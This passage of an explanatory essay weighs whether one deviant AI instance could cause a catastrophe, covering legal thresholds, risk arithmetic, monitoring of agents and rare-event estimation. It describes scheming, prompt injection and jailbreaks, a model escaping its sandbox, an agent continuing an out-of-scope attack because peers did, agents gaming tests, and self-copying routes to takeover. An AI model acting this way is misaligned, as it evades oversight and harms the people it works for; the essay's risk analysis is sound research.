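# Could a single deviant AI instance cause a catastrophe without recruiting other instances?

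## What is a single AI instance, and what counts as a catastrophe?

Companies run many copies of the same AI model at once. One copy might answer a student's chemistry question while another rewrites a bank's software, and the two have no contact unless somebody sets it up. AI safety researchers disagree about what would happen if a few copies began behaving in seriously harmful ways while the rest worked as usual. Pessimists argue that with millions of copies running, only one attempt has to succeed to cause a catastrophe. Optimists reply that a lone copy has few resources, cannot keep up a long effort, and will meet other copies that report it or refuse to help.

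Much of that disagreement depends on what people mean by "one copy" and "catastrophe". A copy that starts a hundred helpers counts as one AI under some definitions and 101 under others. An incident that seriously injures 51 people can meet the threshold in California's law on catastrophic AI risk, though it is far less severe than the end of civilisation.

### Models, weights and instances

A *model* is a trained AI system. Training leaves a company with a file of numbers called *weights*. SB 53, a California law on the most powerful models, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The file does nothing until an operator loads it onto specialised chips, where a program feeds in text and computes a reply. An operator with enough chips can load the same file any number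 of times.

An *instance* is one running copy of a model with its own task and memory. Its *run* lasts from the moment someone starts it until the task ends or someone shuts it down. The weights normally stay the same throughout. Two instances of the same model differ in the text they are working from, which includes their instructions, the conversation so far, and the documents they have opened. That text serves as the instance's memory, and it is lost when the run ends unless a person or the instance itself saves it to a file.

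Many instances now work as *agents*, carrying out a task over many steps by running commands and editing files while a person checks in occasionally. An agent may also have permission to start other instances, called *sub-agents*, give each a part of the job and collect the results. Each sub-agent starts with an empty memory and receives only what the agent writes to it.

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that about 30,000 agents had been doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The figure covers only one platform at one company and excludes every instance that serves a customer. Instances also work in groups. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a project in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel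 and shared their findings through a common forum.

### How one instance can deviate while its twins do not

All instances of a model share the same weights, so they mostly behave alike. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that copies of the same weights are highly correlated in their alignment, meaning that if one has the aims its makers intended, the others probably do too. He adds in a footnote that each copy's circumstances still affect what it does. A *deviant instance* is one that acts against its instructions in a seriously harmful way while most instances of the same model do not.

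Chance alone can produce a deviant instance. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. A single unlikely draw therefore changes the input to every later step, and two instances with identical instructions can end up behaving quite differently. Suppose that at a certain point in a task the model gives a probability of 0.999 to asking for permission and 0.001 to going ahead without it. Of 30,000 instances that reach that point, about 30 will go ahead without permission. Operators can reduce the randomness, but many products leave some in.

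An unusual task or conversation can also produce a single deviant instance, without any chance variation in sampling. For example, one instance among thousands might find a file of passwords while stuck on a task that nobody could complete honestly. The model might behave badly every time it met that situation, but only one instance has met it so far. This is a harder problem for developers than sampling, because rerunning ordinary tasks a million times gives a good estimate of how often chance leads to bad behavior but may never recreate the unusual situation.

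Outsiders can also create the unusual situation on purpose. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. In a *jailbreak*, a user writes a message designed to get the model to break its developer's rules. Either attack reaches only the instances that read the text, but text is easy to copy, so an attacker who succeeds with one instance can often try the same text on thousands.

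The last possibility is that somebody changes the weights. An employee or a thief with access to the file could train it a little further and run the altered version in one place, while all other instances keep running the original. The altered file is technically a new model, so this case fits less neatly than the others, but from the outside it looks the same, because one copy misbehaves while its supposedly identical copies do not. California's SB 53 lists unauthorised modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report to the state.

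Some triggers could make every copy deviate at about the same time. The most discussed is *scheming*, in which a model comes out of training with aims that it conceals. Because those aims are in the weights, every instance has them from the start. Longer reflection might be another trigger. Tests are short compared with real use, and an instance that worked on its own for weeks could reach conclusions about its own values that never appeared in testing, much as a busy person with a few weeks off may come to question their career. A third possible trigger is new experience. A news event that nearly all instances read about could put them all in a situation unlike anything in training.

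Of these, only scheming is shared across instances from the start. An instance that reaches a dangerous conclusion through reflection makes its copies deviant only if it can pass its reasoning on to them, and a novel situation may arise for only one instance. So reflection could produce one deviant instance where agents work in isolation and hundreds where they share a forum.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic says its monitoring looks for both patterns. One system screens every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000. Another system checks the records afterwards, partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. The number of blocks doesn't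 show how many instances deviate, because a filter of this kind can stop harmless actions and let harmful ones through.

### Counting AIs

Carlsmith also defines power-seeking as an AI's attempts to gain or keep power in problematic ways that nobody intended. He calls it *unilateral* when a single AI is enough to bring about the danger in question, and *multilateral* when it takes several. In *coordinated* multilateral power-seeking, the AIs work together, as when an AI assigned to monitor another recognises its misconduct and approves it anyway. They can do this without communicating if each can anticipate what the other will do. In *uncoordinated* multilateral power-seeking, the AIs go rogue separately. In Carlsmith's example, company A's best model goes rogue, people turn to company B's model for help in stopping it, and company B's model then goes rogue independently.

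A scenario that requires several AIs depends on more conditions than one that requires a single AI. All of the AIs must be misaligned, and they must either be able and willing to coordinate or go rogue around the same time, because a long gap would let people deal with the first before the next one starts. Carlsmith acknowledges that the line between coordinated and uncoordinated can blur. For example, a war might change the prospects of many AIs at once, or one AI's open bid for power might tempt others to join in. He does not conclude from the extra conditions that scenarios with several AIs are less worrying. He thinks people may well avoid building a single AI that could take over the world by itself, but his hope that they will depends on other powerful AIs keeping it in check, which leaves the world vulnerable if several of them go rogue.

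His terms cover bids for power, but an instance could kill a great many people without seeking power. For example, an agent might wreck a water-treatment plant because it badly misinterpreted its task.

A single AI is harder to define. Carlsmith used to count a set of instances as one agent if they worked towards the same outcomes in the world and came from the same lineage, which included copies, updated versions that kept the goals, and new agents that old ones had trained to share them. Copies that each cared only about their own fate did not qualify. He compares this to cloning, where a selfish person's clones are rivals but an altruist's clones are, for practical purposes, more of the altruist. He has since proposed a simpler definition, in which a single AI is one copy of a given set of weights and every other copy is a different AI.

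He expects this definition to give some counterintuitive results. If one copy escapes and copies itself, and the copies together take over, the definition counts this as the work of many AIs. He is still inclined to call it unilateral, because the loss of control stems from a single AI. Similarly, one conversation with Claude may involve several copies of the same weights, though it feels like dealing with a single agent. He concedes that his definition depends heavily on how the weights are stored and accessed.

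The second difficulty is more serious than he thinks. In a data centre, one loaded copy of the weights commonly serves many conversations at once, and the operator may route successive steps of one conversation to different loaded copies. Taken literally, the proposal would count a hundred strangers' conversations as one AI and one long conversation as several. The definition of an instance avoids this problem by counting by task and memory, so that an instance is one thread of work, whichever chips run it.

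The older definition, by goals and descent, would work less well here. If twins with the same goals are one agent, then an instance that recruits ten thousand of its twins is still acting alone. That would exclude the optimists' point about other instances refusing to help before anyone has tested it.

A *lone instance* gets no help from any other instance. *Recruitment* means drawing in instances that someone else started for another purpose. Using sub-agents or copies falls between acting alone and recruitment. Human helpers do not count as instances.

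| Case | Where the help comes from | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| An instance directs 100 sub-agents | Instances that it started itself | Middle case |
| An instance copies itself (*self-copying*) | Instances that it started itself | Middle case |
| An instance leaves notes that others follow | Instances that someone else started for other work | Recruitment |
| An instance hires a human | A person | Still a lone instance |

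Sub-agents and copies are an intermediate case. They multiply the labour available to the deviant instance, which does not have to find them or draw them away from other work. But each is a separate instance that reads its instructions afresh and might refuse them. Using them counts as recruitment only if the deviant instance did not start them. For example, it is recruitment if a company's scheduling software launched a hundred agents and the deviant instance redirected them to its own ends.

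Leaving a harmful note for other instances counts as recruitment. People are most likely to dispute this case, because the writer and the readers never meet and the writer's run may be over by the time anyone opens the file. Recruiting this way takes little effort. In the nine-agent project, one bad post on the forum could have reached the eight other agents. Awkwardly, the definition also covers notes that an instance leaves for its own successors. If a user starts a fresh instance each morning to continue yesterday's job, and yesterday's instance left it a harmful plan, then yesterday's instance has recruited, even though the user would say that the same assistant had been at work all week.

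Dependence on people limits what an instance can do, because a hired human can refuse the job or call the police. Dependence on other instances is a separate limit, and it is the one pessimists and optimists disagree about. The wording of the question also matters, because "without recruiting other instances" allows sub-agents and copies, while "alone" excludes them.

### Three tiers of catastrophe

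The lowest tier is a *mass-casualty disaster*, for which California's SB 53 sets numerical thresholds. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises the statute, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute concerns a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most powerful models will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

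New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same thresholds as California's law, though older summaries give different ones. The first version, which the governor signed in December 2025, defined "critical harm" as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment replaced that term with California's "catastrophic risk", as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also excludes falls in share value from the damage that counts, so a stock-market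 panic would not reach the threshold through those losses alone.

Under these definitions, an event can be a catastrophe even if nobody dies, since 51 serious injuries are enough. The model need only contribute materially, so an event still counts if it had human accomplices. The definitions apply to each incident and don't specify a number of instances, so a $1 billion loss counts whether one copy or ten thousand contributed to it.

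The middle tier, *global catastrophe*, means the death of a substantial share of humanity, or damage on that scale. Neither statute sets a number for it. SB 53 does require large developers to set and publish their own thresholds, which may have several tiers, but these are for how dangerous a model's capabilities are, not for how much harm results. If a substantial share means a tenth of humanity, that is roughly 800 million people, about 16 million times the 50 in the statutes.

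*Loss of human control* is the highest tier, in which humanity permanently loses its power over its own future. It is close to what philosophers call an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), adopts Toby Ord's definition of that term as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". A pandemic that killed a third of the world's people would be a global catastrophe but not a loss of human control, because the survivors would still be in charge of what was left. The two statutes use "loss of control" much more narrowly, to mean that a developer has lost control of one model, possibly for only a few hours. They make this a reportable incident if it causes death or injury.

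The same act can count as a catastrophe at one tier but not at another. Suppose an instance with administrator rights at a cloud-computing company deletes the data and backups of several thousand business customers. If the losses exceed $1 billion and the deletion counts as a cyberattack without human oversight, this is the kind of event SB 53 was written to prevent. It would still fall far short of the middle tier. Customers would rebuild and sue, and some would go bankrupt. To kill a substantial share of humanity by similar means, an attacker would have to disable power, water and food supplies across many countries faster than people could repair them. That would take far more work, and access to far more than one company's systems.

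However, causing more harm does not always require more participants. A contagious pathogen keeps spreading without further help from whoever released it, so a single release by one instance could in principle cause a disaster that grows from the lowest tier to the middle one. Permanent power over the survivors would still require something more than the release.

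## Is one success among millions of attempts enough?

The pessimist argument has four premises. First, companies run enormous numbers of AI instances. Second, training cannot reduce the rate of seriously harmful behaviour to exactly zero, so some instances will deviate. Third, some of those instances will attempt a catastrophe. Fourth, one successful attempt is enough.

Deployed language models are used often enough to give a rare failure millions of chances to occur. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put their traffic at billions of queries a day, while a typical safety test contains hundreds or thousands. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that even a very small failure rate adds up to many failures over millions of uses. The number might then keep growing, he argues, because an AI that copies itself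 can turn one failure into many, and because competition may favour systems whose bad behaviour helps them persist. He accepts that many applications can tolerate imperfect behaviour, but not that making failures rare solves the problem. However, he doesn't estimate a failure rate, and his point about copying no longer concerns a single instance acting alone.

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who writes the newsletter The Real AI, holds a strong version of the third premise. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* he calls it "basically guaranteed" that somebody's instance of a superintelligent AI will go rogue, unless people change course or something else kills them first. The user might tell it to, it might misread a command, or it might just "snap". He thinks today's agents already go rogue but are not yet capable enough to stop people from unplugging them.

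Krueger is more cautious about the fourth premise. His post opens with a war game that the human side lost to a single hidden AI, but he thinks the real outcome would depend on what the rogue AI was up against. Similarly, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that a single rogue AI "could potentially do a lot of damage", but he is thinking of one with the electrical power of a large computing cluster.

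Krueger also objects that many people and papers treat it as good news that AIs will lie, cheat, steal or kill only about 1% of the time, an attitude he has never seen anyone defend to his satisfaction. At 10 million runs a day, 1% would be 100,000 misbehaving instances. The complaint is fair, but the rate alone doesn't establish the risk of catastrophe, because a 1% rate in a test designed to provoke bad behaviour doesn't translate into 1% of ordinary runs, and most lies are nowhere near an attempted catastrophe.

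### The arithmetic

Let p be the probability that a single run causes a catastrophe. The run then passes without one with probability 1 − p. If runs are independent of each other, the probability that N runs all pass without one is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The probability of at least one catastrophe is the remainder:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is tiny, P is approximately 1 − e^(−Np), where Np is the expected number of catastrophes. An Np of 0.01 gives a risk of about 1%, an Np of 1 gives 63%, and an Np of 5 gives more than 99%. So "one success is enough" is true for any p above zero if N can grow without limit, but the case for worry this decade depends on whether Np over that period is close to 1 or far below it.

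A run has to produce a deviant instance (probability d), that instance has to attempt a catastrophe (probability a), and the attempt has to succeed (probability s), so p = d × a × s. As an invented example, suppose companies run 10 million instances a day, one in 10 million is deviant, and 1% of deviant instances attempt a catastrophe. On average, that makes one deviant instance a day and 3.65 attempts a year, so the expected number of successes a year is 3.65 × s.

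| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Risk over one year | Risk over ten years | Average number of failures before the first success | Average wait for the first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 999 | 274 years |
| 1 in 100 | 3.6% | 31% | 99 | 27 years |
| 1 in 10 | 31% | 97% | 9 | 2.7 years |

Nobody has measured any of the three probabilities. Anthropic's count of blocked agent decisions doesn't supply d, because one run can contain many decisions. The value of a is a guess about motives that nobody has observed. The value of s depends mostly on computing power, money and sustained effort, and it surely differs between the tiers of catastrophe. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* argues that extinction would be hard to bring about. That is a reason to expect a very low s at the top tier, but it has little bearing on a billion-dollar cyberattack.

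The calculation can overstate the risk if N includes every run in the world, because an instance answering a chemistry question in a chat window can't do much harm even if it wants to. If only one run in a thousand has the access that a catastrophe requires, either N or s must be reduced a thousandfold. The argument is strongest when the runs most likely to deviate also have the most access. An agent on a long task with administrator rights has more opportunities to go wrong and can do more harm if it does.

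### Failed attempts as warnings

At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the world would see an average of 999 failed attempts before the first catastrophe. At 1 in 10, it would see nine. Optimists can fairly argue that people would respond to 999 failed attempts, so the formula must overstate the risk because it keeps the success rate, p, constant.

The number of failed attempts before the first success can differ widely from the average. The first attempt succeeds, giving no warning at all, with probability s. If s is 1 in 10, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the first three attempts succeeds.

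Suppose developers and governments learn from each failed attempt and cut the next one's chance of success by a fifth. If the first attempt has a 1 in 10 chance, the probability that any attempt ever succeeds is about 40%, even if the attempts never stop. If the first attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance, that probability is about 0.5%. Without learning, both figures would be 100%, because endless attempts at constant odds eventually succeed. So learning greatly reduces the risk when each attempt has a very small chance of success, but helps much less when the chance is higher, because an attempt may succeed before there is time to learn.

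The reply also depends on people noticing the failures. If only one failure in ten comes to light, the 40% in the example rises to about 98% and the 0.5% to about 5%. A failed attempt may look like an ordinary software fault or the work of a human hacker, and a deviant instance has every reason to prefer that. Krueger pointed out that OpenAI did not know for days that one of its models had escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it). OpenAI is a large, well-staffed developer and had the logs. It did find out, however, so the escape was noticed late rather than missed altogether.

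Capability may also jump between attempts. At the example's rate of 3.65 attempts a year, a developer that replaces its model twice a year would see only one or two failures per model. Even four failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 53%, and that figure applies only to the old model. A run of clumsy failures by one generation shows that instances do make attempts. It might also reassure the people who saw it, but it is very weak evidence about the odds for a successor that plans better.

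A successful attack at the lowest tier, say one that does $1 billion of damage, would be a disaster. It would also be a very strong warning about the higher tiers, whereas a success at the highest tier would offer no such lesson.

### If anyone could, would someone?

All this depends on some instance trying. The best evidence that one will comes from people, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out the argument years before anyone ran millions of agents.

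In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a world where physics lets anyone set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He argues that cities would soon start to disappear. Any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to do it, whether from ideology, revenge, delusion, extortion or curiosity, so in a large population somebody almost certainly will. He calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the *apocalyptic residual*, and thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it. In a world of eight billion, that would be over 8,000 people.

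Bostrom separates two situations that the phrase "one success is enough" conflates. In the first, a single act can devastate civilisation, which he defines as killing at least 15% of the world's population or cutting global output by more than half for over a decade. In the second, a single act destroys a city, and civilisation falls because hundreds of people each do this separately, without needing to recruit anyone. Similarly, hundreds of AI instances could together cause a global catastrophe without any contact with one another, if each caused a mass-casualty disaster for its own reasons.

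He also explains why shrinking the residual helps so little. If one person is enough, halving the number of dangerous people does nothing unless none are left. Since nobody knows in advance how destructive the next technology will be, he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely, and estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk by 5% or 10%. The same reasoning applies to p. Suppose someone thinks the yearly Np could be anywhere from one in a thousand to a thousand, with every value equally plausible on a logarithmic scale. The average risk is then about 54%, and halving the rate of deviance lowers it only to about 49%, because catastrophe is either nearly certain or nearly impossible over most of that range. For someone with firmer grounds for thinking Np is small, halving the rate halves the risk.

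Critics have mostly doubted that the condition in Bostrom's conditional holds, rather than attacking the conditional itself. A reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, questions the popular claim that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, because its author had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these. That is a good objection to the idea that the world has been getting steadily more vulnerable, but not to the claim about what would follow if an individual act became powerful enough.

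A more important weakness here is that Bostrom's argument relies on human diversity, with motives that vary so widely that somebody holds even the most extreme ones. Copies of a single model are far less diverse than eight billion people. The set of copies willing to cause a catastrophe (Bostrom's "residual") might be empty, or it might include nearly all of them if the training went wrong. The copies do meet very diverse situations, which partly makes up for their lack of diverse characters, but nobody knows how far situations alone can push a model that generally behaves well.

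Deviant instances need not have bad motives either. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider N agents who all want what is best for everyone and who can each take some drastic step alone. The step has a true value V*, which is negative, so it is a bad idea. Each agent estimates the value with a random error, and acts if the estimate comes out positive. The probability that one agent makes this mistake is p = 1 − F(−V*), where F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. The probability that at least one of them does is the same expression as before:

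P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N

If agents' errors in judging an act's value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the act's true value is −1, a single agent has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. With four agents, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%. If the true value is −4, about 32 out of a million independent judges would still think the act was a good idea. At −5, there is about a 25% chance that at least one of the million would. An instance could make this kind of error by deleting a company's records because it had sincerely but wrongly concluded that the company was dangerous.

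*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral acts have often turned out well, and it quotes a concession by Bostrom and colleagues about how their principle fares when tested against history. The objection may be right about human history, but it concerns whether the average unilateral act is bad, while the formula assumes that the act is bad.

A second, more useful reply is that agents who know about the curse can correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues show that an agent should assume everyone else has judged the step a mistake, and so require a higher estimate of its value before acting. In one version of their model, the required estimate is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that people wrongly treat the curse as a defect of agents in general. Copies of one model ought to be unusually good at this correction,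 since each can assume that the others reason as it does. But an instance must first think of itself as one of many, and it also needs a rough idea of how many others face the same choice, which it often lacks.

Copies also share their errors. If a million copies of a model made exactly the same mistake about every question, they would be no more likely than one copy to take a step worth −1. So the curse is mild when errors are shared, but only if the shared judgement is right, because if it's wrong, all million copies act.

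### When copies fail together

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but runs of the same model share any flaw that training left in the weights.

In the riskier case from the table, each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of success, and the expected number of catastrophes is 0.365 a year. The developer doesn't know the true rate of deviance. Suppose there's a 90% chance that the model is sound and never produces a deviant instance, and a 10% chance that it has a flaw and produces one in every million runs. The average rate is still one in 10 million. If the model is flawed, there are 36.5 attempts a year and an expected 3.65 successes, so at least one success is about 97% likely. The overall risk of at least one catastrophe in the year is therefore about 9.7%, down from 31% if the rate were known to be one in 10 million.

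The expected number of catastrophes is 0.365 in both versions, but they now come in clusters, with none in nine cases out of ten and three or four in the tenth. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, such as permanent loss of control, correlation reduces the expected harm because later successes in a cluster do no extra damage. For mass-casualty disasters, correlation doesn't change the average harm, but it makes the bad case worse by leaving less time to recover between events.

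Correlation also makes warnings more informative. If the model were flawed, attempts would come about every ten days, and the probability of a month without any would be only about 5%. A quiet month would therefore cut the probability that the model is flawed from 10% to about 0.5%. A single attempt would prove that the model is flawed and that more attempts are coming, with about a 26% chance of a success in the following 30 days unless somebody shut the model down. So a developer whose copies are correlated can learn much faster than one whose copies fail independently, if it can see the attempts and is willing to act on the first. This makes the optimists' case much stronger than in the simple version of the argument, where each failure looks like bad luck.

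Market concentration is the most obvious example of this in the wider economy. Insurers can easily absorb independent losses because premiums from many policyholders cover the few who have losses. But in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so one defect can hit a large share of policyholders at once. They also warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew cover.

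Shared weights are one cause of clustering, and contact between instances is another. Großmann quotes an agent that took part in the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it." Its probability of deviating depended on what the others did, so N runs are not N independent draws when instances can see one another.

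The economy can link instances that never communicate. The economist Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models many small firms that each hand their computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent puts an amount a into useful work and diverts an amount b to an unauthorised task, such as gaming its own performance test. The more capacity agents divert across the whole economy, the higher the probability q of a common loss, which hits all firms at once and leaves only a fraction ρ of output. The agent cares about two things, and maximises

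m × (expected profit from useful work) + (score from the unauthorised task), where m = 1 − q + ρq

The factor m is the share of profit that people can expect to keep. If q is 10% and a common loss destroys half of output, m is 0.95. But m does not reduce the agent's score from the unauthorised task, because passing a test today still counts even if the economy crashes next year.

Diversion then has two opposing effects. When agents divert a lot, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and the remaining useful AI work becomes more profitable at the margin, which draws agents back to it. But diversion also raises q, which lowers m and makes useful work less attractive relative to cheating. If the second effect is strong enough, the economy can have two stable outcomes, one with little diversion and one with a lot, and the expectation of a crash helps produce the behaviour that makes a crash likely.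 Pinter asked frontier language models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates gave a single outcome with fairly low diversion. These values are model estimates, not measurements, and he presents the result as exploratory.

In Pinter's model, each firm is too small to move q, and the loss results from all the firms' petty diversion together. The model therefore shows how AI agents could cause a very large loss without any one of them attempting a catastrophe. A search for the one instance that succeeds would miss a loss of this kind.

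### Estimating rates too small to see

The illustrative figures matter so much that it would be better to replace them with measurements. The simplest approach is to run the model many times and count the failures. If n tests produce no failures, the true failure rate p could still be above zero. The usual practice is to find the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 1,000 clean tests the rate could still be 3 in 1,000. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 10 million is deviant takes 30 million clean runs, and showing that fewer than one run in a billion involves an attempted catastrophe takes 3 billion.

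Deployment supplies that many runs. At 10 million runs a day, collecting the first sample of 30 million would take three days, and the second sample of 3 billion would take 300. But by then the model is already in use, which defeats the purpose of testing it first, and the bound on the failure rate holds only if someone would have spotted every failure.

Jones and colleagues get more information from a small test by estimating the probability that each query produces bad behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did. They call this the query's *elicitation probability*, and estimate it, for example, by sampling the same query many times or by reading the probability the model assigns to a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 queries with no bad behaviour then still yields 1,000 probabilities, some much higher than others. These probabilities determine the risk in deployment, which is one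 minus the product of all the (1 − p_i), where p_i is the elicitation probability of the i-th query. This is the same formula as before, except that each run has its own p.

Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers extrapolate the upper tail. They transform each probability into a score, −log(−log p), take the ten highest scores in the test, and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of its rarity. They then extend the line to estimate the highest score in a sample a hundred times larger. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, gives reason to expect a straight line under fairly general conditions.

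They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, generating up to 100,000 queries for each to check their forecasts against actual results. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 86% of the time. They also forecast the chance that a specific harmful answer would appear at least once in up to 500,000 queries. Forecasts based on 1,000 queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.5 for a simpler statistical method. This overall risk could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed. In another experiment, they wrote 100,000 different instructions for AI assistants and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights elsewhere. The forecasts of the worst case were off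 by about 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

An error of 1.3 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 20. Applied to the expected number of catastrophes in the first row of the table, it would turn a yearly risk of 0.4% into anything between 0.02% and 7%. That is far better than no forecast and could help a developer decide whether to delay a release, but it could not settle a disagreement between an optimist and a pessimist. The extrapolation needed in practice is also much longer than those Jones and colleagues tested. Their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test set, while going from 1,000 tests to a year of the illustrative traffic is a jump of more than three million times. They also assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, though they acknowledge that attackers adapt to the model and that users put models to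 new uses. Multiple-choice answers also may not reflect what an agent does when it has real tools.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) deals with the other source of deviance, where the input stays the same and the model happens to draw unlikely words. It uses *importance sampling*, an old statistical technique that samples from a version of the process in which the rare event is common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a model does something terrible once in a billion runs. A modified copy does it once in ten runs, and each of those bad runs is a hundred million times more likely under the modified copy than under the original. Each bad run then counts as a hundred-millionth of a run. Multiplying that by one tenth gives the correct rate of one in a billion, estimated from a few dozen samples.

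The hard part is making the modified copy. Yang and colleagues train the model's own weights to make the event more likely, with a second training term that limits how far the copy drifts from the original. They tested this on more than 300 events, some with probabilities of one in a billion, in two small models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the setting that was easiest to verify, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. On the smaller model, 128 samples were enough for an estimate that was nearly always within about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

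The main danger is an event that can happen in several ways. If training pushes the copy towards one of them, the others rarely appear in the sample, and the estimate comes out much too low with no sign of error. The researchers chose events whose true probability they could work out independently, such as whether certain words appear in a text. Those events are very different from a frontier agent wiping a database on the fortieth step of a task. The method also requires defining the event before searching for it.

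Neither method can find a failure that depends on a situation nobody has thought to include. They also measure only d and, with a good enough simulation, a. A laboratory can count how often a model starts copying its weights or attacking a water utility in a test environment, but it can't sample the real world's response, which makes up most of s. A tenfold error in s changes the estimated risk as much as a tenfold error in any other factor.

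## How far do limits on computing power and money hold back one instance?

An attempt's chance of success depends partly on the instance's resources, and a single instance has few. It generates text at a limited speed, on chips that somebody else pays for, and it stops running when they stop paying. Optimists infer that a lone instance has too few resources to cause a catastrophe.

Writers who fear AI have answered this objection in different ways. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, replies that one instance of a far more capable AI need not be comparable to one person, and that software spreads quickly to as many computers as are available. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, concedes more of the objection. He thinks AIs no smarter than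 people could still defeat humanity, but only by coming to rival it in total population and resources. For an AI at roughly human level, then, the dispute is about whether one instance could become very many.

### What one instance produces in a day

An instance that writes 100 tokens a second without a break produces 8.64 million tokens a day. That speed is realistic for current models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests commercial models, lists GPT-5.6 Terra at 104 tokens a second and Claude Opus 5 at 52 in *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra*, but its *Claude Opus 5* page lists that model at 80. Some developers also sell faster output. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), customers can run Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, up to two and a half times as fast for twice the price.

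At $20 per million tokens, a day's output costs about $173. Current prices vary widely around that rate. The table uses TecAdmin's listed prices, except for the cheapest model, whose price comes from *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026).

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 8.64 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | $346 |
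| Gemini 4 Carbon, from December 2026 | $20 | $173 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $15 | $130 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | $86 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $4 |

These costs leave out input. An agent rereads its whole history at each step, and although providers charge much less for text they have recently processed, the total can still be large. Suppose an instance of Fable 5.2 keeps 200,000 tokens in memory and takes a step after every 1,000 tokens it writes. In a day it takes 8,640 steps and rereads over 1.7 billion tokens, which at the discounted rate of $0.20 per million costs another $346 and doubles the bill. But real agents spend much of their time waiting for their tools, so few would write 8.64 million tokens in a day.

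Actual spending is of the same order of magnitude. According to figures published by OpenAI and reported by the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run models by mid-August 2026, and its research staff logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human shift. If an agent-workday also lasts eight hours, and both figures fit the same typical researcher, one agent costs about $24 an hour, or $570 for 24 hours.

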